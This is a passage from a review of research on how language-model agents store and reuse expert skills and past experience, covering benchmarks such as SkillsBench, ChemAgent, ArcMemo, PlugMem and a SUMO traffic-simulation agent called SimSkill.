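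| Abaqus manual | On demand, through a separate agent that returns a short answer | None | The commands for scripts |

The planning agent has its own notes on the modelling decisions most prone to error, such as which family of elements to use. These are the closest thing in the system to expert heuristics. The agent first writes its script using what it learned in training and consults the manual only if verification finds an error, which avoids repeating what the model already knows.

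Lei and colleagues tested the system on six engineering problems with published answers, running each three times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 16 of the 18 runs, the result was within 10% of the published answer. The context was about 11,000 tokens at the start of each state and stayed below 55,000, even in a run with 1,144 calls to the model.

In one of the two failed runs, two steps used different units. The agent noticed the mismatch only when it extracted the results, and its repair damaged the model. In the other, the agent reported a stress of about the right size but with the wrong sign, and the written checks missed the mistake because nobody had thought to include a check for it.

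Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, played the engineer. It is more capable than the model whose work it reviewed, but it did not have the published answers. It made corrections in 27 of 134 reviews, all on engineering questions such as the direction of a load. Some of the system's expertise therefore came from this reviewer during the run rather than from what people had written beforehand.

Lei and colleagues ran no baselines or ablations, so it is unclear how much the notes, the skills or the sequence of states contributed. Sonnet 4.5 might have solved some of the problems with a plain prompt, and its training data may have included the published answers. They measured how the system limits its context at every call, so the evidence for that is stronger than the evidence that the expert notes help.

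### AutoMind: advice from competition forums

In *AutoMind*, Luo, Ou and colleagues (2025) tested their agent without its expert knowledge. The agent enters data-science competitions, where the task is to train a model that predicts accurately. Its knowledge base contains 3,237 forum posts explaining solutions to 455 competitions on the website Kaggle, and recent papers from leading conferences and journals.

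People wrote the posts and papers, and a language model sorts them. It labels each post five times with categories such as image classification and settles disagreements by vote. For a new competition, the agent labels the competition in the same way, searches for similar items under each label, removes solutions to that competition and ranks the rest. Searching by description alone works less well, because the technique a competition needs may not be obvious from its description. On 15 tasks, adding labels to a similarity search raised precision, the share of retrieved items that were relevant, from 52% to 84%. The agent reads papers when it drafts a solution and forum posts when it improves one that already works.

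Across 15 past competitions, the agent beat 41% of human competitors on average with the knowledge base and 33% without it. Removing the base lowered the share from 33% to 21% in the middle tier of difficulty, but only from 26% to 24% in the hardest tier. In the easiest tier, the best of three attempts was slightly better without the base.

On a newer task, predicting whether molecules will bind to a drug target, removing the knowledge base lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.19. With the base, the agent found two papers on similar predictions and designed a neural network based on them. Without it, the agent fed summary statistics about the molecules into a simple network.

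Luo and colleagues also removed a coding procedure that splits complicated plans into steps and tests each one. In the middle tier, this lowered the share of competitors beaten by 13.2 points, about as much as removing the knowledge base did (11.8 points). But the share of valid solutions fell by 27.6 points without the procedure and by only 5.6 without the knowledge base. In these tests, expert knowledge mainly improved solutions that already worked, and the procedure mainly kept the code working.

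The figures come from DeepSeek-V3, which is far behind current models. Newer models may have learned many of the tricks in the knowledge base during training, so it might help them less.

### SkillsBench: the same tasks with and without skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader and more recent test. Its organisers selected 87 tasks from 400 submissions. Each task comes with data, human-written instructions, a set of skills curated by people and a program that checks the answer. The skills must apply to a class of problems and must not contain the answer, and the instructions do not mention the skills. Li and colleagues tested 18 pairings of a model with an agent program, running each task three times with the skills and three times without.

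Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pairing improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gains also varied by field:

| Field | Gain in points | With skills | Without skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
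| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most in fields whose specialised procedures are rare in training data. A low starting score does not explain why some fields gain more than others, since agents without skills did nearly as well in natural science as in mathematics.

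In one hydrology task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. The US Geological Survey's standard method fits a statistical curve, the log-Pearson type III distribution, to past flows. Without skills, agents tried other curves or simple thresholds and passed once in 54 runs. With a skill that named the method and the code for it, they passed 37 times. The models had probably met this distribution in training, so the skill may have helped by specifying when to use it. *SciVisAgentSkills* (2026) also found that field-specific skills raised the average performance of general coding agents on scientific data analysis and visualisation.

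Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, only four runs out of 54, so some of these losses may be due to chance. But when Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills, they found similar problems in several tasks. Some skills led agents to use elaborate methods when a simple one would have worked, or replaced a better approach the model would have chosen unaided. Others required software the agent could not debug. Li and colleagues recommend that skills include conditions for their use and a simpler fallback.

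Tasks with short or medium-length skills gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest documentation gained 0.7 points.

The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates what a typical user would see, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. They also had no control in which agents received the same amount of irrelevant text.

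### Skills that models write for themselves

Writing skills for agents by hand is slow, but the agents Li and colleagues tested did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. Each agent read a task and wrote skills for it without solving it, and a new session then attempted the task with only those skills. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 34.9% of the time with its own skills, compared with 43.0% without skills and 61.2% with human-curated ones. For the two other pairings of agent and model, the drop from having no skills was more than 11 points.

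Poor advice explains only part of this. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined from the other two pairings, the agent never opened the skills. In one Claude Code task, writing the skills took up the whole run. But some advice was wrong. In a 3D scan task, the coordinates were in millimetres according to the generated skill, and the agent's answer for the object's mass was off by a factor of 1,000. The human-curated skill included a warning against that assumption. This example is debatable, because the organisers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading too.

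The agents in that experiment had no results to learn from when they wrote their skills. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) tested skills that agents wrote from working experience. These helped, but even the best method closed only about 45% of the performance gap between having no skills and having human-written ones. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) also found that self-written skills were better than none but worse than human-written ones. However, the *SkillLearnBench* comparison favours human-written skills, because the benchmark's designers chose tasks that agents could reliably solve only with those skills.

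Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, got a different result on workplace tasks. They pasted skills directly into the prompt, so the model did not have to find them, and compared handcrafted skills adapted from public sources with broader ones that a language model drafted. On the data-science tasks, the average pass rate across their 13 models works out at 32.9% without skills, 33.2% with the handcrafted ones and 38.0% with the generated ones.

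These results are compatible if a skill's usefulness depends on what it contains, not who wrote it. A specialist can describe a convention or a quirk of the data that a model would not guess, but a model can write general good practice just as well.

### Advice the model already has

General good practice may not be worth adding. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports no significant gain from model-written skills on 56 data-science tasks across nine model configurations. The skills were redundant where models already did well, and where models did moderately well, they sometimes conflicted with approaches the models would otherwise have taken. When models did badly, the main obstacle was statistical reasoning, which the skills did not fix.

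Copying a particular expert has a similar problem. Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, compiled files from the public work of four well-known people and gave them to an agent. The agent answered all 20 questions about obscure positions those people had taken, compared with at most 10 from the model's own knowledge. A keyword search of the same sources answered 15 to 17, so most of the benefit came from having the material, and it is unclear whether condensing it helped. On 16 new decisions that called for the experts' principles, the agent scored between 94% and 100% with or without a file. Scores without a file were already too high for the test to show whether the files passed on any of the experts' judgement.

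Before storing a heuristic, it is useful to run the agent without it. If the chemist's agent already lowers the mixing fraction for metals, the rule takes up space needlessly and may mislead the agent on other materials.

### Using a rule on a different task

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, argue that the skills in SkillsBench fit their tasks too closely. For a task on counting flood days, for example, the skills named the data service to call, gave the web address of the flood thresholds and included code for counting the days. Li and colleagues screened out skills that contained answers, but a skill can pass that screening and still be useful for only a narrow set of requests.

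Liu and colleagues reran 84 of the tasks while making it harder for the agent to get the right skills. They added 34,198 public skills for the agent to search, and in one condition removed the curated ones. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

| Skills available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, which the agent could choose to load | 51.2% |
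| Curated skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| Public and curated skills, which the agent had to search | 40.1% |
| Public skills only, which the agent had to search | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Most of the loss occurred while the curated skills were still available. The agent often didn't load them, especially when they were mixed with others. But skills written for other purposes helped little, as the last two rows show, and two weaker models did slightly worse with them than with no skills.

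Adapting a skill to the new task can help. On a separate set of general tasks, Opus 4.6's pass rate rose from 57.7% to 65.5% when it could search for skills and rewrite them for the task. Without adaptation, even a skill for the same tool may not carry over. Belikova and colleagues found that refining a skill for handling PDF files on project managers' tasks made results worse on data scientists' tasks, and vice versa. In astrophysics, *Stargazer* (2026) found that a skill drawn from a model's successes on easy problems mostly saved effort on easy problems and did little for hard ones.

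### Who keeps the rules correct

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes expert-written skills as precise but slow to maintain. People and models often share the work of writing them. Kassis and colleagues usually start with a language model's draft, review it by hand, test the basic workflow where they can, and revise the skill as users report problems. Human-written and model-written skills therefore often differ mainly in who checked the text.

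*Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that a new software release can make a skill wrong without producing an error message. For instance, if an update to a simulation program changed the units of a setting, an agent following the old instructions might get a plausible but wrong answer. Someone has to compare each skill with each new release of its software, which means many comparisons for a library of 163 skills.

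Kassis notes that papers and talks may leave out what experts learn from decades of practice, such as which warning signs matter and when to abandon a standard method. He suggests interviewing experts about specific cases, or having an agent observe their work for months and ask about decisions while the details are fresh. The experts could then correct the rules the agent drew from those cases.

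## Reusing past solutions: chemistry problems, puzzles and general tasks

Rules supplied by experts are already general, but an agent that learns from its own work has only records of particular runs, and the next problem will differ from all of them. The agent can keep every detail of a run or have a model reduce it to a lesson that is easier to apply to other problems. Some experiments since 2023 have found that full records work better, and others have found that lessons do. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how closely the test problems resembled the stored ones.

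### ExpeL: whole runs and lessons

ExpeL, an agent from 2023, kept both forms of memory. It attempted each practice task several times, reflecting after every failure as Reflexion does, and saved the failed and successful runs. GPT-4 then compared failures with successes at the same task, looked for patterns shared by successes at different tasks, and kept a list of lessons. It could add a lesson, edit one, or vote one up or down, and the program deleted any lesson whose score fell to zero. On a new task, the agent received the whole list and the successful runs from the most similar tasks.

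*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested each form of memory separately on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. GPT-3.5 chose the actions.

| Success rate | No memory | Lessons only | Past runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28% | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| ALFWorld | 40% | 50% | 55% | 59% |

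Lessons helped more with the questions, while past runs helped more with the chores, where the agent has to use a fixed set of commands in a workable order. But the runs had to be relevant. When the program chose them at random, success on ALFWorld fell from 59% to 42.5%, little better than with no memory.

Zhao and colleagues also tried using experience from HotpotQA on FEVER, where the agent checks whether claims are true. They gave GPT-4 the HotpotQA lessons and a few FEVER examples, and it wrote a short set of instructions for the new task. Success rose from 63% to 70%. Without the examples, success rose only to 65%.

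The agent retrieved no HotpotQA runs in this test, so its only experience from HotpotQA came through the lessons. But HotpotQA and FEVER use the same Wikipedia search tool, so the agent had little to adapt to. The test also lacked a condition in which GPT-4 wrote instructions from the FEVER examples without the lessons, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-4 explaining the new task well.

### ChemAgent: storing the parts of a problem

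Textbook chemistry problems rarely come up twice, but steps within them do, such as converting a wavelength into an energy. *ChemAgent* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore stores the steps separately in a library. The researchers tested it on the chemistry part of SciBench, a set of university-level problems from four textbooks. They started the library with 43 problems that had worked solutions and tested the system on 229 others.

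To build the library, a language model separates the given conditions of each worked problem from the question. It divides the question into sub-tasks and matches each one to the relevant part of the textbook solution. It also rates its confidence in the results, and the program discards those that score too low. What remains goes into *execution memory*, where each entry has the form

$$U_i = (C, T_i, O_i)$$

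with *C* the conditions, *T<sub>i</sub>* the sub-task and *O<sub>i</sub>* its solution. *Planning memory* holds summaries of strategy: which formulas and ideas a problem needed, and in what order, without the numbers. *Knowledge memory* contains principles and formulas that the model writes down from its own training while it works on a problem. The program discards these afterwards, so knowledge memory carries nothing from one problem to the next.

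ChemAgent then handles a new problem as follows:

1. The model reads up to two entries from planning memory and splits the problem into one to three sub-tasks, each with a goal and milestones. If a sub-task proves too hard, the model splits it again.
2. For each sub-task, the program looks in execution memory for up to four similar ones. If none is similar enough, the model invents practice problems on the same topic, solves them and uses those as examples.
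3. The model lists the formulas it needs, reasons through the sub-task and writes Python code to calculate the answer.
4. A separate check looks for wrong formulas, constants and units. If it finds a mistake, the model revises the answer or plans the remaining sub-tasks again.
5. The program adds the solved sub-task to execution memory and a summary of the strategy to planning memory.

The program calculates the similarity of two texts from their embeddings:

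$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

With GPT-4, ChemAgent averaged 57.2% across the four textbooks. GPT-4 scored 19.5% when it answered directly, 43.6% when it could write Python code, and 47.7% with StructChem, an earlier method that prompts the model to list formulas and review its reasoning. Removing ChemAgent's checking step lowered its average to 52.1%, and removing memory as well lowered it to 49.2%. Memory therefore added 2.9 of the 37.7 points gained over direct answers, and most of the rest came from splitting problems up and calculating with code.

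A further test, without the checking step, removed the memories one at a time. Converted from percentages into problems solved, the results were:

| Memories available | Problems solved, out of 229 |
|---|---|
| None | 118 |
| Planning and execution | 118 |
| Execution and knowledge | 122 |
| Planning and knowledge, with two fixed worked examples in place of execution memory | 123 |
| All three | 123 |

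When the agent had only the two memories that last between problems, they made no difference to its total. Giving it the same two human-written examples for every sub-task worked as well as searching the library. Tang and colleagues suggest that the library was too small, particularly for the physical chemistry textbook, which had 16 worked problems for 107 test problems. That is plausible, but they lacked the computing budget to test a larger library. Differences of four or five problems could also be due to chance.

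Memory helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its average from 24.7% to 31.8%. The quality of the entries also mattered. On the 49 problems about chemical kinetics, GPT-4 scored 38.8% with no memory, 44.9% with a library it had written itself, 36.7% with one written by GPT-3.5, and 28.6% with a mixture of the two libraries.

The library can grow during testing. When the agent went through the kinetics problems repeatedly, saving each correct solution for use on the others, its score gradually rose above 44.9%. But the program used the answer key to decide what to save. An agent helping a working chemist would have no answer key, so it would sometimes save its mistakes.

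All these models are old; the GPT-4 version dates from November 2023. Current models can probably solve most textbook problems of this kind without a library, so the failures are more likely to remain relevant than the scores. One failure involved a problem about the entropy of a gas during adiabatic compression, in which no heat enters or leaves. The program retrieved similarly worded solutions about entropy and compression, but none involved an adiabatic process, and they led the agent to the wrong method.

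### One solution in three forms

An invented example shows why that single word matters. Suppose an agent has solved this problem: a piston slowly compresses one mole of an ideal gas from 10 litres to 5, while a water bath keeps the gas at 300 K. By how much does the entropy of the gas change? The answer is

$$\Delta S = nR\ln\frac{V_2}{V_1} = 1 \times 8.314 \times \ln\frac{5}{10} = -5.76 \text{ J/K}$$

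where *n* is the number of moles, *R* is the gas constant, and *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> are the volumes before and after. The agent's program could store this as:

- a *full solution*, with the problem, the numbers, the code and the answer;
- a *rule*: for slow compression of an ideal gas at constant temperature, the entropy change is *nR* ln(*V*<sub>2</sub>/*V*<sub>1</sub>);
- a *concept*: entropy change depends only on the starting and final states, so choose any reversible path between them and add up the heat divided by the temperature along it.

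In the first of three new problems, a piston slowly compresses two moles of gas from 12 litres to 4 at a constant 350 K. In the second, a piston slowly compresses the original gas from 10 litres to 5 in an insulated cylinder. In the third, one mole of gas at 300 K fills 5 litres of an insulated container until a partition breaks, and the gas rushes into a vacuum and fills 10 litres.

| New problem | Correct answer | Full solution | Rule | Concept |
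|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant temperature | −18.27 J/K | Works with new numbers | Works at once | Works, but the agent must derive the formula |
| Insulated cylinder | 0 | Gives −5.76 if the agent copies it | Does not apply | Works: the process is reversible and no heat flows |
| Broken partition | +5.76 J/K | Works in reverse, if the agent sees why | Does not seem to apply | Works, once the agent finds a reversible path |

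The rule is the best form for the first problem, and the concept is best for the second. In the second problem, the gas warms as the piston compresses it, and the warming raises its entropy by exactly as much as the smaller volume lowers it.

The third problem is easiest when the agent uses two of the forms together. No heat flows here either, but the process is irreversible, so the answer is not zero. An ideal gas stays at the same temperature when it expands into a vacuum, so its starting and final states are those of the original problem, swapped. From the concept, the agent knows to look for a reversible path between them, and the full solution provides one.

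The rule is safe only while it keeps its condition. If a model shortened it to "for compression of an ideal gas", the agent would apply it to the insulated cylinder and wrongly get −5.76. Instructions for writing memories can make this mistake more likely. *Memory as Belief* (2026) prompts the model to generalise away one-off numbers and compounds when it writes lessons, and to keep only reusable formulas. This is sensible for most details, but if the stored problem gave only "300 K" without the words "constant temperature", deleting the number would also delete the condition.

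### ArcMemo: concepts that fit together

ArcMemo stores concepts instead of solutions. Ho, Si and colleagues (2025) tested it on puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning about patterns. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

One puzzle might require counting objects, drawing a column for each count and sorting the columns. A single memory entry containing all of these steps will match few other puzzles, even though many involve counting or sorting. Ho and colleagues wanted separate entries that a model could recombine, and tried two formats.

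The simpler format pairs a situation with a suggestion. In early trials, the model occasionally put several ideas into one entry. The stricter format, which borrows from programming, gives each concept a name, a description, cues for when it is relevant, and typed inputs and outputs that indicate which concepts can connect. An input can itself be a procedure. For example, "sort objects" takes a comparison method as an input, so one entry covers sorting by size, colour or position.

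A model writes these entries by first turning a solution into pseudocode, an outline of the steps without programming details. It then extracts concepts, reusing or revising existing ones where it can. For a new puzzle, a reasoning model picks concepts whose cues fit, then looks for others that could supply their inputs. In an early trial, searching by embeddings lowered the score from 26% to 22% because the search found concepts with similar words that had little to do with the puzzle.

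ArcMemo's memory started with solutions that people had written for 160 training puzzles. OpenAI's o4-mini then tried 100 other puzzles, twice each. Ho and colleagues compared ArcMemo with a "cheatsheet", a single document of advice that a model compiles from earlier solutions and pastes into every prompt. They also let the model retry after seeing whether its program worked on the example grids.

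| Memory | Score with no retries | Score after two retries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 69.0% |
| Cheatsheet | 57.7% | 71.3% |
| Situations and suggestions | 56.7% | 67.7% |
| Structured concepts, with selection | 59.3% | 70.8% |
| Structured concepts, all in the prompt | 55.2% | 70.0% |

The rise from 55.2% to 59.3% is the 7.5% relative gain that Ho and colleagues report. That is about four more puzzles solved per 100, and the score without memory varied by about three points between runs. Before retries, the concepts gave no gain without selection. After two retries, the advantage over no memory shrank to less than two points, and the cheatsheet was slightly ahead. Ho and colleagues think a model with more attempts can rediscover many of the ideas that memory would have supplied.

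The experiment provides less evidence about concepts versus instances than its design suggests, because the cheatsheet is already a summary and no condition stored the original solutions and retrieved similar ones. Ho and colleagues did, however, examine five puzzles that were solved with the full set of structured concepts but not with the cheatsheet, and five for which the reverse was true. They could trace all five of the successes with the concepts to something in that memory, but only two of the five with the cheatsheet.

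A small trial with ten puzzles suggested the opposite. Each hand-written concept had five versions, from very detailed to very general, and the agent solved the most puzzles, four out of ten, with the most detailed versions. The concepts were written for these puzzles, so the agent did not have to find them. Detail makes an entry more useful once the agent has the right one, but harder to match to a new problem.

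Most of these tests used a fixed memory. When the agent also updated the simpler-format memory from its own solutions during the test, its score was no better at first but rose from 67.7% to 70.0% after two retries. By then it had more solved puzzles to learn from.

### PlugMem: facts, instructions and their sources

ArcMemo's typed concepts suit puzzles that a short program can solve, while *PlugMem* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims for a format that suits any task. It starts from Tulving's division between episodic and semantic memory, and treats raw episodes mainly as evidence from which a model should extract two kinds of knowledge.

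The program first rewrites every step of a run in a standard form: what the agent observed, the state of the task, the action, the immediate subgoal and how well the action served that subgoal. A model then extracts *propositions*, single factual statements with a few labels for the concepts they mention. It also divides the run wherever the subgoal changes and, for each part, writes a *prescription*, a general procedure attached to the goal it achieves. One prescription for finding the cheapest version of a product is to search for it, sort by price and check the variants. Every proposition and prescription is linked to the episode it came from.

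For a new task, a model selects which kind of memory to emphasise. The program retrieves entries close to the question, and the model uses them to name further concepts or goals to search for. For example, if the question is when the singer of a certain song was born, the search first identifies the singer and then looks for their birth year. Finally, a model condenses the results into a short note for the agent.

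The links to episodes are useful when an extracted statement has lost too much detail. In one test, a user asked how many weddings they had attended that year, and some of the extracted statements were too vague to tell whether they described the same wedding. The program followed their links back to the original conversations, which named the couples and the places, so the agent could count the weddings.

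Yang and colleagues used the same module on three benchmarks. LongMemEval consists of questions about long chat histories, HotpotQA of questions about Wikipedia articles, and WebArena of tasks on simulated websites, including a shop and GitLab, a site for managing software projects. They compared the module with alternatives that included search over the raw text and systems designed for one benchmark.

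| Score | No memory | Search over raw text | Best specialised system | PlugMem without extracted knowledge | PlugMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 14.8% | 63.6% | 73.0% | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| HotpotQA | 22.1% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 51.4% | 61.4% |
| WebArena, shopping | 43.6% | 42.3% | 28.2% | 51.7% | 58.4% |
| WebArena, GitLab | 39.2% | 41.3% | 27.3% | 42.0% | 55.2% |

The last two columns are the most informative because they compare raw and extracted memory within one system. Extraction added 7 to 13 points. PlugMem's notes were also short, averaging 301 tokens on WebArena, compared with 8,733 for search over raw text.

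Two things make the WebArena result look better than it is. Before the final test, Yang and colleagues added 46 human demonstrations to PlugMem's memory. Without them, PlugMem scored 52.3% on shopping and 51.0% on GitLab, still well above the agent without memory. The final tasks also used the same templates as tasks the agent had already attempted, with different details. On the 38 tasks that involved several websites, PlugMem scored 21.6% against 15.8%, a difference of about two tasks.

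One design worked on three dissimilar benchmarks, but nothing the agent learned on one helped it with another. For example, chat histories did not improve its performance on shopping tasks. The models used, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, are also well behind current ones.

### How far the new task is from the old one

In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the greater distance directly by giving a coding agent memories from several benchmarks, but never from the one they were testing it on. The six tests ranged from short programming exercises to machine-learning research and the replication of scientific results. GPT-5-mini powered the agent and wrote the memories, which took four forms. The agent received the three closest memories at the start of each task.

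| Form of memory | Average over all six | Replicating scientific results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 11.1% |
| Commands and their results | 53.4% | 12.2% |
| Reusable sequences of actions | 53.8% | 11.1% |
| Summary of the run, with reasons for success or failure | 54.6% | 13.3% |
| General insights that name no files or other details | 56.0% | 18.9% |

Each insight has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice, following the format of *ReasoningBank* (2025). The order of the averages suggests that more abstract memories help more, though the differences from one average to the next are small. In one failure, the agent copied commands from a stored run on house prices, including an option that its version of the software no longer accepted. Another agent succeeded with an insight from the same benchmark, which was to read the evaluation code first and adapt to changes in the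 software.

The gains came mostly from passing on good working practices, such as inspecting files before editing them and testing a change before submitting it. Only 5.5% of the gains came from passing on an algorithm or problem-solving strategy. If this holds for simulation work, the chemist's agent might learn from experience in another field to check its units, but it would be unlikely to learn a mixing fraction for copper.

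The evidence favours keeping the raw solutions when new tasks are close to old ones. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a long series of ARC-style puzzles with correct solutions, then tested it on new puzzles of the same types. It scored 76.6% with the raw solutions in memory, but 43.2% when it had to turn each solution into lessons and keep rewriting them.

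Rewriting earlier lessons did more damage than abstraction itself. When the model only added lessons, without seeing or changing the earlier ones, it scored 70.0%. In another test, GPT-5.4 could solve 19 puzzles without any memory. After ten rounds of updating its lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, it solved only ten. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

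Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the model sometimes merged lessons from unrelated types of puzzle or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. When the puzzles were too alike, it wrote lessons that fitted only those examples. Stronger models also had problems. When GPT-5.5 managed its own notes, its score rose from 78% without memory to 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps.

The two studies are compatible. Kim and colleagues wrote each insight once and made the agent use memories from other kinds of work, whose details were mostly a distraction. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested familiar types of puzzle, where the agent often needed the details. ExpeL showed the same pattern. Its stored runs helped most with household chores, and its lessons carried over to fact-checking.

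Even a closely matching procedure can mislead an agent if it was stored for the opposite goal. *STRATA* (2026) describes a group of tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, that an agent could solve without memory. A system that stored concrete procedures retrieved one for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal. The agent followed it exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. *STRATA* adds links between procedures that look alike but have opposite goals, so that retrieving one also retrieves a warning and the correct alternative. When a rule placed these links automatically, the average score on ScienceWorld rose from 78.7 to 96.7, though the model still had to follow the warning.

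Some recent scientific agents store past experience in several forms. *DrugSAGE* (2026) describes a drug-discovery agent that keeps complete solutions with their settings and scores, a record of which changes improved them, and logs of errors with the fixes that worked. *MUSE* (2026) gives a scientific coding agent general lessons and approaches to similar problems at the start, and adds details of past implementations only when they are relevant to the current step. *Learning How to Remember* (2026) describes storing experience at several levels of abstraction and choosing a level for each new task.

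*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that saving the original record needs no further calls to a model, while a summary needs at least one. But a long record can later fill the context window. An agent can limit this by reading the rule first and opening the record it came from only when the new problem might fall outside the rule's conditions, as with the gas in the insulated cylinder.

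## SimSkill: three stores for a traffic-simulation agent

*SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and Bie, 2026) describes an agent that keeps full records of its runs and the rules and procedures it has drawn from them, but seldom goes back to the records. The agent works with SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. SUMO models every vehicle and pedestrian individually and lets other software control them during a simulation, according to the project's home page (Eclipse SUMO, *Simulation of Urban MObility*). An engineer can use it to test new signal timings before changing them on a real street.

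SimSkill spent about 80 hours over five days practicing on tasks it set itself. It ran on a laptop and used Claude Opus 5 as its model. It started with a few basics, such as how to build a single junction, and ended with 150 skills and 153 pages of facts.

### The stores on disk

Liu, Wang and Bie define the agent's persistent state at step *t* of its learning as

$$M_t = (E_t, P_t, S_t)$$

where *E*, *P* and *S* are its episodic, procedural and semantic memories. All three are ordinary files.

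| Store | Form on disk | Contents of one item | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | A timestamped episode for every task | The task, the memories used, each attempt with its scripts, the verdicts and the final output | Choosing practice tasks and updating the other two stores |
| Procedural | A folder for every skill | Instructions, checks and known failures, often with scripts | Solving tasks |
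| Semantic | A page for every concept, linked to others as in a wiki | A summary, keywords, dates, sources and an explanation | Solving tasks |

For a task *q*, the agent retrieves

$$R(q) = \text{TopK}(q;\, P_t \cup S_t), \qquad |R(q)| \le 10$$

The model compares the task with the skill descriptions and an index of page summaries and keywords. It picks at most ten items in total from the two stores and opens an item's full text only when needed.

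This formula omits *E<sub>t</sub>* because the agent does not normally read old episodes while solving a task. A chemist's agent built this way would not remember that a mixing fraction of 0.3 had failed on copper unless the model had copied that detail into a skill or a page.

### One practice task from start to finish

To choose each practice task, a curriculum agent reads the skill descriptions, the page index and the records of failed tasks, and looks for a gap. It once found that the library's traffic-light controllers either followed a fixed plan or reacted to traffic already present, and that none used predicted arrivals to plan ahead. It therefore proposed building two predictive controllers and comparing them at different traffic levels.

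Retrieval returned six skills, including one for a reactive controller and one for forecasting traffic from a saved simulation state, along with pages on related topics. None of them covered how to build a predictive controller, so a second agent, the action agent, had to combine them and write the rest. An action agent can correct and rerun its scripts up to five times before reporting its results.

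A third agent, the critic, then checks whether the results can be reproduced, whether the report matches the output files, and whether every part of the task is complete. If the critic rejects the work, a new action agent starts again with the critic's comments but without the earlier debugging history. The system allows three such attempts.

The first attempt at predictive control ran successfully and produced a full report. The critic rejected it because a flaw in the experiment made the comparison of controllers unreliable and because the agent had not verified important claims. The second action agent tested each controller with a range of settings, compared its planning algorithm with an exhaustive search, and separated the effect of the forecasts from that of the planning. The critic accepted this version after running nine checks of its own.

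The study did not establish that predictive control was better, but it changed all three stores:

- *Episodic memory* gained a record of the task, including the rejected attempt and the critic's reasons.
- *Procedural memory* gained a skill for predictive control, with three scripts. The agent also revised two older skills, adding a requirement to test a controller's own constraints before comparing it with others.
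- *Semantic memory* gained a page on when anticipating traffic is useful and what limits its value. The agent also corrected an existing page about saving and restoring a simulation.

### How an episode becomes a skill or a page

After the critic's final verdict, the model consolidates the episode *e<sub>t</sub>*:

$$(P_{t+1}, S_{t+1}) = I(P_t, S_t, e_t)$$

*I* stands for a set of written instructions that the model follows. The model reads the task, the action agent's report and the critic's comments, and checks whether they contain anything new and reusable. If not, it stops. Otherwise it looks for a similar skill or page to update, and creates a new one only if it finds none. Lessons about how to do something go into skills, and lessons about how traffic or SUMO behaves go into pages. The model then links the item to related ones and records the change in a log.

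The task itself need not have succeeded. In another episode, the curriculum agent found no method in its memory for simulating a fixed fleet of shared bicycles, and wrongly concluded that SUMO couldn't do it. The action agent tried three times to confirm this, and each time a better test showed that the supposed limitation came from how the agent had set up the simulation. On the second attempt, for example, it concluded that SUMO could not give a traveller whichever bicycle was free. SUMO has a setting for this, but the agent's test had used invalid routes and suppressed the error messages.

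The model wrote a page on what SUMO can and cannot do with shared bicycles and corrected two other pages. It did not write a skill for working around the imaginary limitation. The curriculum agent also adopted a rule that missing information in its memory is not evidence that SUMO lacks a feature. Without the critic, the first false conclusion might have gone into the wiki and misled later runs.

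SimSkill draws its skills from work that the agent has carried out and the critic has examined. This gives it an advantage over the agents that Li and colleagues tested, which wrote skills before attempting a task and did worse with them than with none. But its check is weaker than the one in *ScienceClaw*, which keeps a change only if it raises the score on independent tasks. SimSkill tests other people's skills on representative tasks before accepting them, but it can add a skill of its own after a single episode. Even if the critic is right that a method worked in that episode, the skill may describe the method too generally.

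### Correcting what is already stored

Some errors appear only when the agent reuses a skill in a new setting. One early skill downloaded street maps for an area given by its coordinates. When the agent needed a map for a task on reconstructing journeys from GPS data, it found that the script failed for places in the western hemisphere. Longitudes there are negative, and the script passed them in a form where the minus sign was read as the start of another command option. The agent fixed the script and the written instructions, so later tasks that used the skill got the corrected version.

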